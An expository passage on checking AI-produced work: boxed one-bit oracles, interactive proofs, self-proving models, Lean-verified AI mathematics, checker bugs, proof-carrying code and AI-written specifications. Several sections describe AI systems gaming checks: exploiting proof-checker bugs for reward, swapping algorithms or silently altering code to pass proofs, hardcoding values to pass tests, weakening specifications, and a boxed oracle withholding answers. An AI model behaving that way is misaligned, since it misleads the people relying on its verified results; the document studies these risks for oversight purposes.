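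Alice also replies that faster mathematics is worth having even if it saves nobody. She imagines progress beyond what people could manage in two hundred years. Bob dismisses this as one contribution among many. His answer makes sense only if the test of an AI project is whether it can end the danger from all other AIs. By the ordinary standards of research, a trustworthy answer to a famous open problem would be a major achievement. AI systems now produce formal proofs of new mathematics, but people usually keep and read the proofs, so these systems don't have the one-bit limit.

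### Getting more out of the box with interactive proofs

A one-bit oracle also cannot provide a design. If engineers ask whether any circuit meets a formal list of requirements and the verifier outputs 1, they learn that such a circuit exists, but they still do not have one. If the AI gives them one, it chooses which of the many acceptable circuits they receive.

One proposal for getting around this uses interactive proofs, in which a prover persuades a verifier. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) describes such a proof as a dialogue in which the verifier poses a series of challenges and the prover responds to each. The prover may lie and may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has little computing power but can make random choices.

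Suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier that two networks of numbered dots joined by lines are different, meaning that no renumbering of the dots turns one into the other. If the networks were the same, a renumbering would be an easy certificate, but nobody knows a certificate of difference that is always short. The prover can instead convince the verifier by answering a series of challenges. In each one, the verifier secretly picks one of the two networks at random, randomly renumbers its dots, and asks the prover which network it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the renumbered copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and has less than one chance in a million of answering 20 challenges correctly.

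Interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, a very large class. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. They include perfect play in many board games extended to boards of any size.

This lets the engineers get a circuit without letting the AI choose it. They first ask whether any valid description of a circuit is shorter than a given number of bits, and repeat the question with other numbers until they know the shortest possible length. They then ask whether any valid description of that length begins with 0. If none does, the first bit must be 1. They continue one bit at a time until they have the one circuit whose description comes first in alphabetical order among the shortest valid ones.

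In this procedure, a "yes" requires only an example, which stays inside the box, while a "no" requires an interactive proof that no suitable circuit exists. A description of 10,000 bits takes roughly 10,000 questions. The AI can refuse to continue at any point, but it can't steer the engineers to a different circuit.

Readers of the proposal doubted that such a system could do anything decisive. Some thought at first that it could report only whether a problem was solvable, but the bit-by-bit procedure removes that limit. Specification remains difficult, and the proposal concedes that nobody has mathematically defined the questions about AI safety that people most want to ask. It suggests that an oracle could find proofs and design hardware and software on request, but that this probably wouldn't be pivotal. It also treats the AI's freedom to withhold answers as a possibly fatal flaw. People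 could stop using an AI that they suspect of refusing, but they can't detect a refusal without knowing how hard the question was.

The theorem about PSPACE also doesn't guarantee that the prover's work is manageable. Computing the replies could be much harder than solving the original problem. For narrower classes of problem, researchers have constructed "doubly efficient" interactive proofs, which keep the work manageable for an honest prover as well as for the verifier. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which had support from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, continues the research on applying them to AI.

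### Models trained to prove their answers

Interactive proofs can also be useful without any confinement. A student who asks a language model an algebra question may know that it scores 90% on algebra tests, but she can't tell from that whether this particular answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier. Shafi Goldwasser helped invent interactive proofs in the 1980s.

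People write the verifier by hand for one kind of question and prove two things about it:

- **Completeness.** An honest prover exists that can always convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- **Soundness.** If an answer is wrong, no prover can convince the verifier with a probability above s, a small number called the soundness error.

Both hold for every possible question. Soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code. Unless s is zero, this guarantee is slightly weaker than an ordinary proof checker's.

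The trained model comes with a different sort of promise. Suppose that, on questions drawn from some stated source, it convinces the verifier with probability β. Then

`probability that its answer is correct ≥ β − s`

because at most a share s of its answers can be wrong and still get through. This is an average, and it may not hold for questions from another source. The soundness of the verifier doesn't depend on where the question came from, so it is what protects the student.

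Even so, the size of s matters. If a model is right only 1% of the time and proves every right answer, and the verifier has s = 1%, then up to 1% of the wrong answers may also get through, so about half of the accepted answers could be wrong. Repeating the conversation with fresh random challenges solves this, since three independent runs reduce the soundness error to one in a million.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 1 and −1. The verifier makes two checks:

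1. 53 divides both 212 and 159.
2. 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide the left-hand side of the second line, so it divides 53 and can't be larger. Both checks are necessary. The number 1 passes the first, since it divides everything, but fails the second, because every whole-number combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The soundness error is zero, and the verifier needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

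The researchers used three methods to train a small language model from scratch, with 6.3 million weights, on numbers up to 10,000. In *transcript learning*, the model learns to imitate examples of correct answers with accepted proofs, which an ordinary program can generate. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training strengthens whatever the verifier accepts. This needs no examples, but it works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. *Annotated transcript learning* adds some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the divisor, to the examples. The model writes these steps out as well, and a simple routine removes them before the verifier checks the proof.

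They then tested each model on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The paper is inconsistent about the third row. Its text gives a final figure of 79.3%, and the starting figure is 40% in one place and 48% in another. The improvement is large by any of these figures, but the run took over a month on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for a run with annotations.

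Proving an answer was much harder for the model than getting it right. When the model was trained with plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected nearly 40% of its answers, but about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong, and a user who gets one can ask again or use a better model. The annotated model proved answers for some pairs that need more steps of Euclid's algorithm than its training examples showed, so it did more than copy the steps it had seen.

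The experiment is a demonstration on a problem that any computer can solve directly. Amit and colleagues also proved that transcript learning produces a self-proving model, but only under conditions that include mathematical requirements on smoothness and shape that neural networks generally don't meet. Each kind of question needs its own verifier and, with their methods, its own model.

They report that a method closely related to verifier feedback has since become a common way to train large language models. This training can make a model better on average, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular answer. To get a guarantee, someone has to run a sound verifier on that answer.

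Nobody knows how to write such a verifier for most of what people ask language models. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day therefore studied verifiers that are trained networks in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). This extends the method to questions that lack a hand-written check, but a trained verifier has no short specification from which to prove its soundness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person as the verifier. The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, but a person reviewing a model's answer may not.

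## How AI-written mathematical proofs are checked

Mathematics already has general-purpose verifiers called proof assistants. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof from almost any branch of mathematics, as long as the proof is written in its formal language. AI systems now do much of that writing, and they output the whole proof, unlike the oracle that outputs one bit. In November 2026, a mathematician released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with an AI model. Within a day, several programs had checked every step, although he admitted that he didn't fully understand the proof himself.

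### From a sentence to an accepted proof

Take the claim that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to state the claim in Lean's language. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give this version:

`∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p`

In English, the statement is that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. `Prime` and `Odd` are defined in Mathlib, a shared library that held about 283,000 theorems in July 2026. Researchers call it autoformalisation when an AI translates an informal statement or proof into a formal language.

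A model then searches for a proof. It proposes a step, and Lean returns either what remains to be proved or an error message, which helps the model choose its next step. Here the search is short because Mathlib already contains a theorem that any prime other than 2 is odd. The model has to show that p isn't 2, which follows from 2 < p, and then apply the theorem. In harder problems, much of the work is finding the few useful theorems among hundreds of thousands.

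The model's script leaves out many details, such as whether "2" means a natural number or a real one. A part of Lean called the elaborator fills these in and produces a proof with every inference written out. The kernel then checks every inference and confirms that the last one yields exactly the stated theorem.

The kernel, the program that checks the proof, is only a couple of thousand lines of code, so experts can study it. It rejects any invalid proof, even if the model guessed badly or the search software has bugs. People can therefore accept a proof they can't read, as long as they trust the kernel.

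Finally, the user can ask Lean to list the axioms the proof depends on. Proofs in Mathlib use at most three standard ones, including one that lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. If the model skipped a step with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof, the list shows it.

A successful check guarantees that one formal statement follows from the listed axioms by Lean's rules, provided that those axioms, the kernel, and the computer it runs on can be trusted. Lean does not compare the formal statement with the English sentence, so a person still has to judge whether the two mean the same thing.

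### The kernel's verdict as a reward

Training a model to write proofs requires grading its attempts, and experts take a long time to read a long proof. The mathematician Terence Tao said of such training that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A kernel can grade attempts continuously, and a sound one never accepts an invalid proof, however convincing it looks.

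Google DeepMind used this approach to train AlphaProof, which it described in *Nature* in November 2025. A language model proposes steps, and a search procedure explores the promising ones. Lean is the verifier in the feedback training described earlier. The system autoformalised about a million competition problems to provide enough exercises. At test time, it also generated tens of millions of variants to practise on problems related to the one it had to solve.

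People translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including one that only 5 of 609 contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a geometry problem in 19 seconds once it had the formal version. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. But AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

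The hand translation mattered because a mistranslated exam question could have earned the system credit for solving a different problem. A mistranslated exercise does less damage in training, because the kernel still correctly checks the proof of the statement the model received, and the model practises on a slightly odd problem. But if the mistranslation makes the statement trivial, the model is rewarded for a proof that takes almost no work.

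Provers trained with feedback from Lean improved quickly. The lecture notes list their results on PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American university competition, translated into Lean.

| System | Date | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 49 of 658 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | 86 |
| Aleph-Prover | January 2026 | 668 of 672 |

Some provers get thousands of attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. This makes scores hard to compare, but the successful proofs are no less reliable, because the kernel rejects the failed attempts.

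The most prominent formal proofs later in 2026 came from systems that also had to find new mathematics. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude did much of the formal work.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. One agent produced nearly all the manuscripts, each from a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A success rate can't be calculated from these figures because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, and a family can contain several proofs.

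About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is roughly 156 results. The others have only written arguments, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of those could contain errors.

Errors came to light after a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. These seventeen manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the collection. That figure includes only problems people noticed almost at once, so it gives little indication of how many errors remain.

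Outside mathematicians had confirmed few of the claims when the manuscripts appeared. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an advisory group OpenAI had consulted said the collection included solutions to hundreds of open questions but did not endorse them. The best-known claims included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

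Another manuscript claimed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis, proved in November, implies this because it puts every nontrivial zero at a real part of exactly 1/2. The November proof therefore gives the manuscript's theorem strong support, but the manuscript's own argument could still be wrong.

OpenAI handled a later result differently. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is half of another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that on 10 November they said they were satisfied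 that the Lean code matched the first half of the problem. They published about a million lines of Lean but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to fully understand.

The physicists judged whether the formal statement was the right one and Lean checked the proof, which is a sensible division of labour. Five people chosen by OpenAI could still have overlooked something in the statement, but the code is public, so other experts can examine it too.

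### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that one of its systems had proved that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) under the same title, the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify a Lean version.

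In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that they contain different arguments. One mismatch concerns an estimate in the paper's Lemma 8.6. The lemma is about a smooth function F that repeats in two directions and has an average of zero. Let N be the operation that takes a function's rate of change along a fixed direction, (√2 − 1, 1), and let N⁻¹ undo it. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The paper states that, for every whole number m from 0 upwards, there is a constant C, which doesn't depend on F, such that

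`‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄`

In the same notation, the closest Lean estimate gives

`‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅`

where K is another such constant. The Lean version is weaker, because it needs to know about one more derivative of F to control the same derivatives of N⁻¹F.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k. Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor that grows like |k|, and taking m derivatives adds a further factor of |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink fast enough to leave terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a series with a fourth power instead of a third, so it needs the extra derivative.

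In the same comparison, Bastounis and colleagues found a bound on fluid pressure for which the Lean code uses a different formula and argument. They give these mismatches as examples and don't estimate how common they are. They describe finding them by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

Lean accepted a proof of the theorem that uses the weaker estimates, so the stronger ones weren't needed. But Lean's check doesn't cover the paper's version of the argument, so a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 would have to check that lemma separately.

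A much simpler experiment by Bastounis and colleagues shows how such a mismatch can arise. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Telling a model to keep revising until Lean accepts its proof encourages it to repair or replace a faulty argument. This is useful for proving theorems, but it misleads a user who wants to know whether the original argument worked.

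Resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing has been proved to be harder, in general, than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Like Rice's theorem, this result doesn't prevent experts from checking a particular case.

OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anders Hansen, one of the researchers who made the comparison, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. The formal theorem therefore has much better support than the paper published with it.

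OpenAI's result addresses versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a breakdown can happen with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that a numerical certificate their proof depends on was not available at first. As of 22 November, nobody outside their team had checked this stronger claim.

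### When the formal statement is wrong

A difference between the written proof and the formal one leaves the theorem intact. A mistake in the formal statement is more serious, because Lean then certifies the wrong theorem. The lecture notes illustrate this with another attempt to state that primes above 2 are odd:

`theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p`

A theorem that applies only if p is prime and equal to 4 is true but useless, because no such number exists. Its name can still look right, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. A reader can catch this problem by asking for an example that meets all the conditions, but in research mathematics the conditions may be so complicated that finding one is itself a hard problem.

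A formal statement can also be wrong because Lean's definitions differ from ordinary usage. In Mathlib, dividing any number by zero gives zero, and the logarithm of zero is zero. These conventions save users from handling undefined expressions, but they can change what a familiar formula means. For positive x, the square root of x equals exp(½ log x). At x = 0 the square root is 0, but Mathlib's conventions make the formula equal to 1. This problem arose in a project to formalise a paper about building all elementary functions from a single operation, and the team had to restate the affected theorems.

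An AI can also put an unproved assumption in the theorem itself, where the list of axioms won't reveal it. A proof of "If A, then B" may depend only on the three standard axioms even if nobody knows whether A is true. Some results in the same project rest on a condition that was never established there, and they are clearly labelled. Without such a label, someone has to read the theorem statement to check what it assumes.

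Some teams have a second model translate the formal statement back into English so people can compare it with the original. This can reveal a missing condition, but the translation may also be inaccurate. For example, a model translating `primes_are_odd` might write the statement people expect instead of what the formal version says. For famous problems, a better safeguard is a formal statement that experts agreed on before anyone claimed a proof. New problems rarely have one, and a large collection of AI-written results needs many new statements at once.

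### Bugs in the checker

The kernel itself might still accept a false proof. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel for years. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them, and there was a short spike in bugs found in the kernel, other Lean proof checkers, and other proof assistants. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. But a model rewarded for every accepted proof has an incentive to do so.

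Lean's developers recommend exporting important proofs and running them through several independently written checkers. The list of axioms reveals the problem with the false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier, but it might not reveal a proof that exploits a bug in the kernel. Such a proof would probably fail in a checker that doesn't share the bug. By December, Breitner had counted 36 checkers in a public collection.

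Different checkers can still share a mistake if the rules of Lean's logic are faulty. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Because that proof assumes that set theory is sound, and something has to check the proof, con-leche makes the trusted base more secure without removing it.

The biggest test of these safeguards was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a function whose zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from a standard estimate. It states that every zero outside a simple, well-known set has a real part of 1/2. On 20 November, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. He also posted a four-page explanation, but conceded that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

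The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct after confirming four things:

1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was right. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully.
2. The code compiled. Dozens of people had compiled it and produced the same exported proof.
3. The code proved that exact statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
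4. The proof was valid. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers all accepted it.

They ran the checkers on an exported file that contained only data, so malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for subtler tampering, such as changes to the Mathlib library that could alter the theorem's meaning unnoticed. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms and that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies. One checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

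Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model had helped write the proof. That would be a weakness on its own, but the checkers' results don't depend on who runs them, and dozens of other people had compiled the same code.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. An error in Mathlib's definitions would also be enough to make it a proof of a different statement, so the experts' reading of the statement matters as much as the number of checkers.

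Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof works. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, unwire.hk reported in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Under its rules, the institute will consider awarding the prize only after the proof has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

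## AI-written software that comes with a proof

A computer program is as precise as a theorem, so people can treat AI-written software much as they treat AI-written mathematics, by checking a proof and disregarding the author. This idea is older than language models.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, designers of operating systems wanted to let other people's programs run inside the system's core, where they would be fast but could also do a lot of damage. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that each such program should come with a formal proof that it obeys the system's rules. A year later Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the method in more detail:

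1. The user publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations a program may perform, the conditions for each, and what must be true when the program starts and finishes.
2. The producer writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends both the code and the proof.
3. The user's computer works out, from the code it received, the exact statement that needs proving. It then checks that the supplied proof establishes that statement.
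4. If the check succeeds, the user can run the program any number of times without further checks.

The program in Necula's example adds up the integers in a list. For every instruction that reads from memory, the statement to be proved includes the condition that the program is allowed to read that address. Because the program contains a loop, the producer must also supply an invariant, a claim that holds at the start of each pass. The invariant here is that one register of the processor holds a list and another holds an integer. The proof shows that the invariant is true on the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the required final condition when the loop ends.

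If someone alters the code on its way to the user, the statement that needs proving changes too, so the old proof will usually fail. If the altered program and proof still pass the check, the altered program also obeys the policy. A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee, because it only shows who produced the code, and even trusted people make mistakes.

The user therefore doesn't have to trust the producer's honesty or anything else on the producer's side, because the proof is about the exact code that arrived and the user's own checker checks that proof. The user still has to trust the checker, the policy and the processor.

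The proof covers only the property in the policy. Necula's policy requires the program to read only permitted memory and to return an integer. A program that returned 0 for every list would also pass.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a correctness proof for part of a compiler. They gave it general guidance and reviewed the result but rarely had to help with the reasoning.

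### Writing the code and the proof together

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave the name "vericoding" to using a model to write verified code from a formal specification. It contrasted this with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from a plain-language description, without a proof.

They used three languages. Dafny and Verus, which is for Rust programs, turn claims about a program into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. In Lean, the model has to guide the proof step by step.

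One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first, so [1, 1] means 3 and [0, 0, 1] means 4. The specification requires the output to contain only 0s and 1s and to represent the sum of the two input numbers.

A model might write a loop that adds one column at a time and carries, as children learn to do at school. It also needs an invariant. Suppose the program has added the first i columns of a and b and is carrying c. Then

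`value(output so far) + c·2^i = value(first i digits of a) + value(first i digits of b)`

Before the loop starts, both sides are 0. If the next two digits are p and q, the program writes a digit d and carries c′, where p + q + c = d + 2c′. Both sides grow by (p + q)·2^i, so they stay equal.

Suppose the model writes a program that omits the last carry. For 3 + 1, the program outputs [0, 0], which means 0. The checker reports that it can't establish the final condition, because the invariant still contains the term c·2^i. The model reads the error, adds the carry as a last digit and tries again. But the checker may report a similar error if the code is right and the invariant is missing, so the model has to work out whether to repair the program or the proof.

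### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Bursuc and Ehrenborg's team collected 12,504 specifications and kept 10,868 after quality checks. They tested nine models, which got five attempts on most tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Specifications collected | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
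| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The Lean percentages leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, which the researchers reported separately. Their headline figures are in the last column, but someone using only one model should expect the lower ones.

The models wrote code easily but struggled with the proofs. Dafny's solver finds many proof steps by itself. Verus also uses a solver, but its proofs must deal with details such as numbers too large for the machine to store. The researchers suspect that models did worst in Lean because their Lean training had mostly been on mathematics.

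Scores were rising quickly. The best model in June 2024 solved 68% of an older set of 782 Dafny programs that lacked only their proofs, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% about a year later.

Most vericoding tasks require one short function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could handle whole repositories, where a proof about one function may depend on facts about many others. The benchmark has 43 Lean repositories with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. The agent has 90 minutes to write every function in a repository and prove every specification.

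GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 repositories, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but Ye and colleagues counted only complete repositories because any unproved specification could hide a bug. Nine of the 16 repositories it left unfinished had more than ten specifications left to prove, often because the agent hadn't found a few invariants that they all needed.

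Agents sometimes made the proof easier by changing the program. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications, and proved all 250 of them. When the agents had to prove those specifications about the original algorithms, they proved only 201.

Other results are higher. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent built on Claude Code proved all 217 lemmas in a set of safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries. People had already proved these lemmas, so the model may have seen similar proofs in training. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Code with the newer Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a set of repository proofs, but only 89 of its solutions counted under stricter rules about which axioms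 a proof may use.

### A compression library built by agents

zlib is a widely used library, written in the language C, that compresses data. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude agents rewrote it in Lean with little human guidance. Their version, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. The agents then proved that, at every compression level,

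`decompress(compress(data, level)) = data`

for any data smaller than one gigabyte. The limit came from the way the agents had built the proof. Slides from Lean (2026) show a later theorem that replaces it with a maximum size chosen by the user.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, concludes that AI capability no longer limits verified software and that better proof tools are needed. The unfinished repositories in Vero suggest that capability is still a limit, although agents given more than 90 minutes might have completed some of them. De Moura also concedes that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system. Agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. It can build the Linux operating system, but nobody has proved it correct, and according to de Moura it contains fixed values that make it pass its tests.

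### What should a sorting program do?

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

The specification also has to say that the output contains the same elements as the input. If that means only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program may turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The requirement has to count repeated numbers. For every value v,

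`count(v, output) = count(v, input)`

If the output must be in ascending order and contain each number as many times as the input does, there is exactly one allowed output for each input. The smallest number must come first, with all its repeats, then the next smallest, and so on.

The specification still sets no limit on running time. A program that tried every possible order until it found an ascending one would satisfy the specification, even though 20 different numbers have more than two billion billion orders. If the program sorts customer records by surname, the specification also doesn't determine the order of two customers called Smith.

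Experts also miss gaps like the empty list. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet an empty result always satisfies it. To close the gap, the specification must also require the result to include every element found in both lists.

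The lean-zip theorem has a similar gap. It would hold even if both functions returned their input unchanged, because decompressing would still give back the original data. The theorem alone doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, or to be in a format that other zlib programs can read. Some of the evidence about the format comes from the tests.

Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, describes a way to find some of these gaps automatically. The method takes an example whose right answer is known, changes the answer, and checks whether the specification rejects it. The common elements of the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], for example, are [2, 3]. GPT-4's specification rejects [2, 3, 5] but accepts both [2] and the empty list. The repaired version rejects all three. In the study that produced this example, the method found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and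 two that contradicted themselves.

### How often AI-written specifications are too weak

There is little evidence on how often specifications fail to match the intended task. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of their successful results by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language or from English, so the proofs were valid but for different tasks from the ones intended. AI models had written many of these translations.

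*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) reports worse results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model. The researchers asked it to insert checks into correct programs. The checks scored 0.63 for holding when the correct program ran, but only 0.26 for rejecting versions of the program with deliberate faults. A check that a list's length is at least zero, for example, is useless because it is true of every list. Newer models probably do better, since GPT-4 wrote considerably better specifications than GPT-3.5 in research that Lahiri cites, but these figures can't show by how much.

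A successful proof is weak evidence that the specification was right. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) notes that a model that sees a faulty program may write a specification that matches the fault, and the verifier then accepts the program. *Spec-Harness* (2026) warns that a model may also quietly change the code to fit its specification. A tool can catch this by comparing the code before and after.

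Strong specifications can be harder to prove as well as to write. In Vero, agents failed most often on requirements that an output account for all the relevant inputs, with a failure rate of 47.1%. The rule that a sorted list keeps every element is one such requirement. A model that writes its own specifications and earns a reward for each proof would therefore gain by leaving such rules out.

Lahiri argues that the main problem in making AI-written code reliable is now intent formalisation, which means turning what a user wants into something a machine can check. The result can range from a few agreed tests to a full specification. Only the user knows whether a request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should produce [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4].

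TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder, though the study was small and used benchmark problems.

De Moura suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification. For sorting, this program could repeatedly take the smallest remaining number. The AI would then write a fast program and prove that it always gives the same output as the slow one. A person still has to judge whether the slow program does the right thing, but that may be much easier than reading a page of logic.

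### What proofs bought in human-built systems

People have used verified systems for long enough to see how they hold up under attack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a project to protect vehicles from remote hacking, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A "Red Team" of professional attackers first spent six weeks trying to break into each unmodified vehicle, with full access to its source code. They found serious weaknesses in all of them, and could take over a small quadcopter in flight.

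Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, using languages and tools that rule out common kinds of bug. They proved three main properties:

- The software never misuses memory in the ways that many attacks depend on.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motor controller.

The Red Team had another six weeks and failed to break in. However, no other group had rewritten the software with equal care but without proofs, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs.

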